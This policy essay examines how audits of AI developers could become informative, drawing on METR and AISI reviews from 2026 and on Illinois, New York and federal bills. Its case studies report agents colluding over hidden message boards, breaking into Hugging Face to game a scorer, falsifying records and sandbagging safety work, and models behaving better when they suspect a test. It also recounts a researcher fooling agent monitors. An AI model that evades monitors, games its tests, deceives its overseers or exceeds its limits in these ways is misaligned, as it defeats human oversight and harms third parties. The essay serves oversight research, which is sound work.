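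METR's quick reviews of new models look like AAL-1 at most. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR took no payment and drafted the summary, but Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it. When METR (2026) reviewed Mythos 5 earlier, it ran 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

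### METR's review of the sabotage report

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to help cause a catastrophe through sabotage, such as by planting flaws in code or doing deliberately poor safety research. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the risk was "very low but not negligible". METR had read the full report, including five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, and sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions.

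METR was much less satisfied with the argument than with the conclusion. Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, and METR expected the model to recognise them as artificial. METR also knew of minor bad behaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had not detected. On one set of METR's long software tasks, Opus 4.6 had cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR said it was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the tests.

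In its review, METR also caught a misleading statistic. Anthropic had reported that none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR pointed out that five of them had originally said this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. Anthropic had published the original answers in another document, but few people compare two long technical documents.

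Private access changed some of METR's views. Anthropic's answers settled several objections, but one answer revealed methodological problems in an experiment, which made METR slightly more suspicious of the other experiments. But METR wrote that the redacted passages had little influence on its conclusions. It also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence was public, and a reviewer who reports before a release won't have it.

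Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR ended up rephrasing just one minor point, to protect confidential details about training. Anthropic revised its own report in response to the review, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR published its reviews of both versions, so readers can see which problems Anthropic fixed only after METR raised them. METR (2026) did the same in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research.

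### A warning about four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, had a broader scope. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to confidential information such as how the companies used them. This avoided the mistake of examining only the public product. The work seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2, though METR's summary doesn't assign it a level.

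METR asked whether AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It reached three conclusions:

- Agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small one.
- They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down.
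- More robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months.

METR drew its evidence on agents' motives mostly from real incidents and from cheating on difficult tasks, and put little weight on artificial demonstrations of bad behaviour. It found that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks or appear to have finished them. But it knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

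A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving model to test the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes. METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to beat, because those models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks.

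An auditor who read only Anthropic's monitoring policy could not have discovered this. But METR stated its main conclusions for all four companies together, so a legislator could learn a good deal about the industry from them, while a customer choosing between OpenAI and Google would learn almost nothing. Companies that agree to take part may also cooperate more willingly when the findings don't single any of them out.

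### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack software when a large group of them broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI then invited outsiders to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the results.

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks by accident and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway.

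Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They read agents' unedited reasoning and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

The depth of access was impressive, but OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven narrow questions. The investigators did not assess:

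- whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective;
- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern;
- how training had produced the behaviour;
- whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work;
- what the agents did after 13 July, when they went on to compromise some of OpenAI's own systems.

A reader would most want these questions answered before deciding whether OpenAI had become safer. The investigators also could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

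The investigators also depended on OpenAI for data. For their first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 agent records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted in a draft that the records were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a broader set of 1,196. METR says the return visits substantially deepened its understanding and led it to revise the report significantly. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, the report would have been much less reliable, even though the investigators would have been just as independent.

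Even in the larger set, about 7% of the records contained entries that agents had falsified, though METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique. The set was also far too large for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse most of it. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the attacking agents. METR caught its AI assistants making errors and judging the agents they studied too charitably, and could not rule out that the assistants had lied.

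OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the scope and terms of the work. METR stated at the top of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected its judgement in drafting and redaction, although it stood by its findings. Gujarat's auditors feared losing fees, and an unpaid investigator can feel a similar pressure if it needs the company's permission to come back.

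### Who found the problems of 2026

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, two days after the main attack began. METR's seven questions did not include who first noticed the attack, but OpenAI later made that information public. Warning signs had appeared much earlier. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

That July, after Anthropic had released Mythos 5, AISI found a separate problem in its own tests of the model. The model was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, but in nine of 43 runs it took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as was then its standard practice, so the test setup was partly to blame. In the worst case, according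 to AISI (2026), the model tried to get malicious code into real software and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says the model caused no real-world harm.

Anthropic disclosed four more break-ins during its own cybersecurity tests between 30 July and 9 September. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models had been told they were in a simulation but had a live internet connection by mistake.

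In July another Claude model sent a false tip to a police website, and the public didn't learn of it until October. People outside Anthropic would have had little chance of tracing the tip to an AI model.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did poor work on some safety research without disclosing it. This would have been even harder for an outsider to find, because someone who saw only the finished work would have had to know how well the model could have done it.

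| Problem | Who brought it to light | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face cut the agents off; OpenAI reported the break-in | July |
| Mythos 5 affects real people in AISI's tests, July | AISI | 4 August |
| Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests | Anthropic | 30 July to 9 September |
| False police tip, July | Anthropic | October |
| GPT-6 Astra's poor safety work | OpenAI | November |

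The people who found these problems mostly held the records or had suffered the attack. Nobody had hired an auditor to look for problems, so this doesn't show that auditors are useless. The table also leaves out problems that nobody has found.

METR deserves some credit for its May report, because the agents at OpenAI behaved much as METR had described, overstepping their limits to complete hard tasks. The Decoder notes that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. But the warning was too general to identify OpenAI's message boards or to indicate that the first big break-in would come from OpenAI rather than, say, Google.

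The Astra case also matters for auditors who use AI to read large volumes of records, as METR did. If a model quietly does poor work on safety research, it might do the same on an audit, and the auditor might not notice.

### What an Illinois report could have shown before the break-in

If the Illinois law had already been in force and an auditor had visited OpenAI in June 2026, the required parts of the report would have differed in how likely they were to contain a warning.

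The compliance finding and the list of material deviations would have helped only if OpenAI had promised something relevant in its framework. If OpenAI committed to keeping agents isolated during tests, the message boards would have been evidence that it broke that commitment. If it promised only to use appropriate security, the auditor could still have reported substantial compliance.

The assessment of internal controls had the best chance of revealing the problem. An auditor could have asked who checks what agents do during training, how quickly that person sees a problem, and whether they can stop a run. Weak answers would have been a warning even if the auditor had never heard of the message boards. Similarly, Donelson and colleagues found that company-wide control weaknesses predicted fraud that auditors had not yet seen.

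The auditor might also have learned about the boards by interviewing OpenAI staff, if any of them already knew in June. Several OpenAI researchers told METR in August that the models had tended to create such boards since at least May. But the Illinois Act gives auditors a right to see materials but not to interview staff, and it doesn't require staff to write down every oddity they notice.

The description of methods could have shown readers that the auditor never examined the test systems, though not the danger itself. They would then have known that a clean report was weak evidence about this risk.

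Ordinary release reviews would have done worse than the Illinois audit, which at least covers how developers manage risks from internal use. METR reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, but about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

Timing would also have been a serious problem. If the boards began on 1 May and the main attack on 11 July, an auditor had 71 days to find the boards before the attack. An auditor who inspected on one random day of the year would have had a 19% chance of arriving in that period. The developer also has 30 days to publish the report. If it used them all, only an inspection in the first 41 days could have warned the public in time, and the chance of that was 11%. These figures assume that the auditor spotted the problem at once and delivered the report the same day. The audit was more likely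 to help OpenAI than the report's readers, because the company could have acted as soon as the auditor mentioned the problem.

### When a model suspects a test

Testers also have to deal with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

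An invented example shows how much damage this could do. Suppose a safe model misbehaves in 1% of tempting situations, whether or not it suspects a test. An unsafe model also misbehaves in 1% of them when it suspects a test, but in 20% when it doesn't. A tester runs 100 cases.

| | Expected failures in 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Safe model | 1 |
| Unsafe model that never suspects a test | 20 |
| Unsafe model that suspects a test in 96 cases | 96 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.20 ≈ 1.8 |

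The tester could easily tell 20 failures from one. The difference between 1.8 and one is small enough that random variation could obscure it, so a good result would be weak evidence of how the model behaves in use.

The 96% figure doesn't prove that this happened, however. A model may suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it would have anyway. It may also have the same suspicion in ordinary use, in which case its behaviour under test would still be a fair guide. The result is misleading if the model behaves differently in the two settings.

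There is some evidence that a model can behave differently when told that its behaviour is being measured. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released alongside Mythos 5.2. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task measured agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

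Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10% of runs across a wider set of tests, against about 30% for the next best model. It still exploited a scoring flaw in an ordinary programming task, so a reader who saw only those scores could overestimate its honesty. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the fall from 34% to 7% comes from a single test environment.

Anthropic has tried to measure evaluation awareness from inside the model. For Mythos 5.2, its tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little about whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the test results for the distortion.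 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

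This makes bad test results more informative than good ones, as with an adverse audit opinion. A model that attacks people it believes to be simulated has at least shown that it will attack on poor evidence that they aren't real. A model that behaves well while suspecting a test may be safe, or may be behaving well only because of that suspicion. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested.

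### How quickly findings go stale

Brundage and colleagues warn that even correct audit conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks if the system changes.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Anyone relying on a review of Mythos 5 in mid-November would have been at least three releases behind. The METR review that accompanied Mythos 5.2 was already out of date when it was published. METR (2026) explains that it recorded its observations on 23 September, from an early version of the model, and refers readers to a newer assessment that drew on much more internal information.

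Judgements about risk have also changed quickly. In March METR agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. By 1 September Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to what Anthropic and others had disclosed about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. METR may still have been right about Opus 4.6, but anyone who had applied its conclusion to Anthropic's models in general would have needed to revise that view within six months.

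The evidence on monitoring is also becoming outdated. METR's relative optimism in May depended on models having to write out their reasoning in readable language. In December, AISI reported that several properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening.

peralice had an even shorter run. Four days before Fable 5.2 came out, peralice had published a finding that models often don't stop cheating when it is obvious that they are under test.

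Findings about how a company is run should stay accurate longer than findings about a particular model. If an auditor reports in January that the safety team has no power to delay a release, that may well still be true in December, whichever model the company is selling by then. This suits the Illinois audit, which has to assess internal controls every year but doesn't have to test a model. But these findings are also the least useful for predicting what the newest model might do.

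## How a report on an AI developer could be made informative

METR and AISI had to negotiate what they could see and publish. A legislature could simply require more. The evidence from other industries suggests seven changes that would make a report more likely to come out differently for a safe developer and a dangerous one:

- the auditor answers fixed questions with countable answers;
- somebody other than the developer writes the criterion;
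- a public body assigns auditors from a pool and pays them;
- a second team back-checks some of the audits;
- the auditor updates the report after a major release or incident;
- the auditor decides what to redact;
- regulators get the full version.

All of these have costs, and there are serious objections to most of them.

### Stating facts and labelling judgements

Buck Shlegeris distinguishes producing facts about a developer from analysing them, and doubts that one organisation should do both. People who are good at breaking into a company's computers may not be good at judging its overall risk, and Shlegeris sees little benefit in having both groups work for the same firm. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors subcontract specialist work, with a lead auditor responsible for the whole report. The lead auditor would rely on tests it might not be able to repeat, so the report should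 identify who produced each important fact.

Shlegeris also distinguishes conclusions that rest on facts stated in the report from those that rest on unstated facts. Shlegeris calls the second kind "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as a criticism. "Based on confidential evidence, the safeguards are adequate" is an example, because readers have to trust the auditor's judgement as well as the auditor's honesty. "The developer ran 57 of its 60 required tests" is not laundering, even though readers can't check it, because they only have to believe that the auditor isn't lying.

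An auditor has to withhold some facts, because the details of a security hole would help thieves. But the auditor can publish all the others and mark the conclusions that depend on the withheld facts.

Shlegeris also points out that making reports easy to compare puts pressure on companies to behave better but discourages them from sharing confidential information with the assessor. A legal right of access would reduce this problem, since a developer could not lawfully respond to a bad result by withholding the same records the next year.

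### What to assume about missing evidence

An auditor who can't see something can either assume the worst or make a best guess. Assuming the worst gives the developer a reason to disclose it, but a best guess is likely to be more accurate.

When a scorer assumes the worst about what a developer hasn't disclosed, the score can be lower than the scorer believes is deserved. AI Lab Watch gave Google, which had disclosed little, a low score for security. In the comments on *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, a reader wrote that Google had better information security than OpenAI and Anthropic, and much more experience of protecting assets. Stein-Perlman, who ran the site, replied, "I share this impression", but said it was hard to capture the quality of security with objective criteria based on public information.

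The company's employees are the people most likely to notice such a mistake, and the site lost credibility with some of them. Google DeepMind similarly told TIME that other low ratings "don't take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts". Outsiders can't tell whether that complaint is fair.

Assuming the worst about what a company withholds is more reasonable when the auditor has a right to see it. Google had a good reason not to publish its defences, since attackers could read them. It would have a much weaker reason to hide them from an auditor who had signed a confidentiality agreement and was working on Google's premises. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse inferences only when a company refuses access without adequate justification, with a fair process for settling disputes.

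For other gaps, the auditor could publish a range. Suppose an auditor asks 20 questions about security and finds 11 good answers, three bad ones and no evidence either way on six. The auditor would then report a score of 11 to 17. The developer can narrow the range by producing evidence, and readers can see how much of a low score comes from missing evidence. The drawback is that the developer and its critics will quote opposite ends of the range.

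### Questions with countable answers

ESG raters disagreed mainly because they measured the same things differently. AI auditors would disagree for the same reason if asked, for example, whether oversight of AI agents is effective, but they would disagree less if asked how many days passed before a person noticed a problem.

Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* uses narrow questions of this kind. One is whether Google discloses details of what it pays its five largest sources of licensed training data. Google answered that it doesn't publicly disclose this, and scored zero. The zero is fair because the index measures disclosure, but giving a zero for the same answer in a safety score would be a guess.

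A safety audit needs questions about what the developer did, such as:

- How many required tests did the developer finish before each release?
- How many releases went ahead over a written objection from safety staff?
- What is the longest time an AI agent broke its limits before a person noticed?
- How many serious faults from the last report has the developer still not fixed?

Auditors can answer these only if staff keep records at the time, which Germer considers a gap in the federal bill.

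The main objection is that companies will learn to produce good numbers. A manager who knows that the auditor counts written objections can ask staff to raise them in conversation instead. The count then falls to zero and the company looks safer. A precise count can also measure the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to know.

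Confidential interviews would help an auditor find objections that nobody wrote down. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own methods and change the scope as problems emerge. A short set of fixed questions would leave auditors time to do this and still let readers compare developers.

Some evidence suggests that a standard format is practical. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tried interview questions, a scoring grid and a report template on two AI systems. One tagged business documents for a large company, and the other helped a public agency allocate housing. The method revealed problems specific to each system. But Kim and colleagues did not try to show that better procedures caused better outcomes, and both systems were far simpler to assess than a frontier developer.

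### A criterion that the developer doesn't write

Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, compares a compliance audit to a professor glancing at an essay to check that the student answered the question. Judging whether the arguments are sound takes far more work. Auditing a developer against a standard it didn't set would show readers whether its promises are good enough, as well as whether it kept them.

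The best argument against such a criterion is that it will soon be out of date. Ziosi and colleagues see this risk in regulating AI early. King says rules written for today's models could become badly calibrated or stop applying, and praises the federal bill for leaving technical standards out of the statute. Fathom, the organisation Freedman runs, makes a similar case for one broad public standard, with licensed verifiers competing to find better ways of testing against it.

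This is a good reason to put detailed standards in regulations, which an agency can revise every year, rather than in a statute. It is a much weaker reason to let each developer write its own standards. Verifiers may disagree about whether a developer meets a very broad standard, but regulators could reduce that disagreement with a few specific minimum rules. For example, they could require extra safeguards for any model that gets a trained biologist past the hardest step in making a weapon, whatever the developer's framework said.

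Whoever writes the rules must also decide whether reports should cover current danger or the developer's readiness for more dangerous models. Shlegeris notes that current risks will probably look inconsequential until shortly before they become severe. But judging readiness depends on contentious assumptions about what future models will do.

The work needs a capable agency. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the jobs the federal bill gives to one new Under Secretary, including licensing verifiers, reviewing incident reports and defining what counts as a substantial change to a model. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, three sets of rules would be due within 180 days. If an overstretched office copied the industry's drafts to meet that deadline, the developers would in effect still be writing the criterion.

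### Choosing, paying and checking the auditor

The Gujarat experiment suggests that auditors report more honestly when the company neither chooses nor directly pays them. The Illinois General Assembly has already required large developers to share the cost of administering the Act, and it could add auditors' fees to that charge. The state would then choose each auditor at random from an approved list.

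The main difficulty is a shortage of experts. Brundage and colleagues report that other fields typically treat an auditor as too dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its yearly fees, and they think AI auditors may struggle to stay below that share. Many of the best-qualified people also own shares in AI developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct stakes in the company they audit, but let other team members keep theirs if disclosed. If several developers share an auditor, secrets could also leak from one to another.

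King thinks competition will keep verifiers good, because no developer wants one with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But a developer that chooses its verifier has little reason to look for a strict one. King relies on the threat of losing the licence to prevent biased or shoddy work.

Back-checks would make that threat more credible. Suppose that hiding a fault is worth $2 million to an auditor in future business, exposure would cost it $10 million, and a back-check finds the fault half the time. An auditor that cares only about money will report the fault if

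share of audits back-checked × 0.5 × $10 million > $2 million

Back-checks must therefore cover more than 40% of audits. If there are five developers, checking two at random each year gives exactly 40%, so the regulator would have to check three. The required share depends heavily on the other numbers:

| Change to the example | Share of audits that back-checks must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
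| Back-checks find the fault 80% of the time | 25% |
| Random assignment cuts the gain from hiding a fault to $500,000 | 10% |
| Exposure costs the auditor only $4 million | 100%, so no number of checks is enough |

Random assignment reduces the number of back-checks needed to keep auditors honest, because an auditor gains less by pleasing a developer that can't rehire it. Back-checks deter inaccurate reporting only if auditors who are caught suffer for it, and the Illinois Act sets no penalties for auditors.

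The money for back-checks should be easy to find. If repeating the most important parts of a $1 million audit cost $500,000, three back-checks would cost $1.5 million a year, which is very little for companies of this size. Finding three more qualified teams would be harder. The profession is also so small that the people checking an audit this year may expect its author to check theirs next year, and both sides may be lenient as a result.

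### Keeping the report current and complete

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine a company's governance once or twice a year, carry out extra reviews after releases and serious incidents, and use automated monitoring for behaviour that can change daily.

Frequent reviews could become expensive and tiring. Anthropic's four releases between 9 June and 9 November 2026 would have triggered four reviews in five months. At $300,000 each, the low end of the estimate for the lightest level of assurance, they would have cost $1.2 million. Each could take weeks, so staff could have spent much of those five months answering auditors' questions. Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new review, so a developer might split one big change into several small ones to avoid a review.

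An expiry condition takes much less work. The auditor states which versions of a model a finding covers, and the finding lapses when the developer replaces them. Readers still don't learn whether the new model is safe, but the developer can't use the old report to suggest that it is.

Giving the auditor control of redactions would stop a developer from removing a finding because it is embarrassing. But the developer's security staff probably know better than the auditor which details would help an attacker, and nobody can take back a secret after publication. As a compromise, the developer could propose each redaction with a reason, the auditor could accept or reject it, and an official could settle disputes quickly. The auditor would also say whether each redacted passage would change a reader's conclusions. METR made a brief, general statement of this kind about its OpenAI investigation.

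Regulators need the full version to check whether the redactions are justified and to act on the redacted information. But their copy would be another target for spies, and employees may be less frank with an auditor if a prosecutor might read their answers. INPO keeps its nuclear reports confidential for much the same reason. The New York State Senate bill would reduce the risk of spying by letting officials inspect the full report without requiring them to keep a copy. Auditors could make employees more willing to speak frankly by leaving out their names, although colleagues in a small safety team might still guess who had spoken.

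### Predictions that can be scored

Even with all these changes, readers would have few results to judge the auditors by. One verdict a year on each of five developers gives five data points, and most verdicts will never have a clear outcome to compare them with. If each developer's auditor also made 40 dated predictions every quarter, there would be 800 predictions a year to score (5 × 40 × 4).

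For example, an auditor might give a 70% chance that the developer will catch an agent using a password without permission before 31 March, or a 40% chance that the developer will fix a certain fault by 30 June. A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score:

score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

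An auditor could get an excellent score just by predicting every week that no catastrophe would happen. To prevent this, a regulator could set the questions and ask forecasters who have only public information to answer them too. If the auditors did no better than the outsiders, they would have learned little from their private access that helped with those questions.

The 800 predictions would not be independent, because one badly run security team could make dozens of predictions about the same developer turn out the same way. Statisticians use a simple formula to adjust for this. Here each prediction shares its developer with 159 others:

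effective number of predictions = 800 ÷ (1 + 159 × correlation between predictions about the same developer)

A correlation of only 0.05 reduces 800 predictions to the equivalent of about 89 independent ones, and a correlation of 1 would reduce them to the equivalent of five.

Most of an auditor's predictions would concern minor events, so a good record would not prove that the auditor could foresee a catastrophe. Developers control some of the outcomes and could hide an incident or rush a repair to affect the score. Someone other than the developer would have to decide what had happened, using records that the developer couldn't secretly alter. Predictions about security faults would have to stay secret until the developer had fixed the faults.

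### A one-page report

The figures in this sketch are invented.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Auditor | Drawn at random, paid by the state, second year with this developer |
| Coverage | All models in use on 31 December, inside or outside the company |
| Required tests finished before release | 57 of 60; one of the missing tests was on biological weapons |
| Releases over a written objection from safety staff | 2 of 9 |
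| Longest time an agent broke its limits before a person noticed | 19 days |
| Serious faults from the last report that are still open | 3 of 8 |
| Security questions | 11 good answers, 3 bad, 6 without evidence |
| Access refused without good reason | Training records for one internal model; auditor assumes the worst |
| Conclusions that rest on unstated facts | 1 of 4, on whether thieves could steal the model weights |
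| Source of the figures | Developer's logs; auditor tested a random sample |
| Redactions | 6, of which 1 would change a reader's conclusions |
| Last year's 160 predictions | Auditor scored 0.14, outside forecasters 0.19 |
| Expiry | Findings about a model lapse when the developer replaces it |

The report has no overall grade, because a pass or fail would hide most of this information. Readers could see at once that the missing biological weapons test matters more than they would guess from the 95% completion rate.

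Other lines would be hard to interpret at first. Readers couldn't tell whether 19 days is unusually long until the other developers had answered the same question. Two releases over objections might show recklessness, or that staff feel free to object and managers sometimes have good reasons to disagree. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. Including a few lines for the company's reply would help with cases like this.

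### How the Illinois, New York and federal designs compare

| Design choice | Illinois law | New York bill | Federal compliance audit | Federal licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, countable questions | No | State could set them | Officials could set them | Officials could set some; verifiers propose their own methods |
| Criterion from outside the developer | Mostly no | Mostly no | Partly | Yes, but very broad |
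| Auditor assigned and paid from a pool | No | No | No | No |
| Back-checks | No | No | No | Allowed, not required |
| Updates after releases or incidents | No | No | No | Partly: every six months, and when new information overturns a favourable finding |
| Auditor controls redactions | No | Mostly: verifier writes the public summary | No | No, but officials can object |
| Full version for regulators | Not required | On request | Unclear | Yes |

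Illinois does worst on this list, although the table omits two strengths of its audit: the assessment of internal controls and the lead auditor's signature. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that requiring a signature has improved financial audits.

The New York bill is better at getting findings to the public and officials. It would also let the state set the minimum content of each report, so regulators could add questions with countable answers without a new law. But even a clear, complete and honest report could be about promises that were easy for the developer to keep.

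The federal verifier comes closest to an informative design. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, it could see unredacted records at any time, which would allow quick updates. But the developer would still choose the verifier. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry, which might expose this problem without fixing it.

King also identifies two gaps in the bill's coverage. A research company could spend well over $10 billion on AI and escape the tougher review because it had little revenue. Officials could raise the computing threshold for a frontier model but not lower it, so a developer that learned to train dangerous models with less computing power could escape the bill altogether.

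Only the Illinois design is law. The New York State Assembly (2026) received its version of the New York bill in July. Saxena (2026) reported in September that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in Congress that summer had reached the House floor.

An Illinois auditor could adopt the easier ideas without a change in the law, by publishing counts, marking the conclusions that rest on unstated facts and saying when a finding expires. The developer could redact some of this, but only on the grounds that the Act allows. Assigned auditors, back-checks and full reports for regulators would need legislation. The state's emergency management agency has to recommend any changes to the Act every year, starting by 1 January 2029, but by then it may have seen only a few audits or none.
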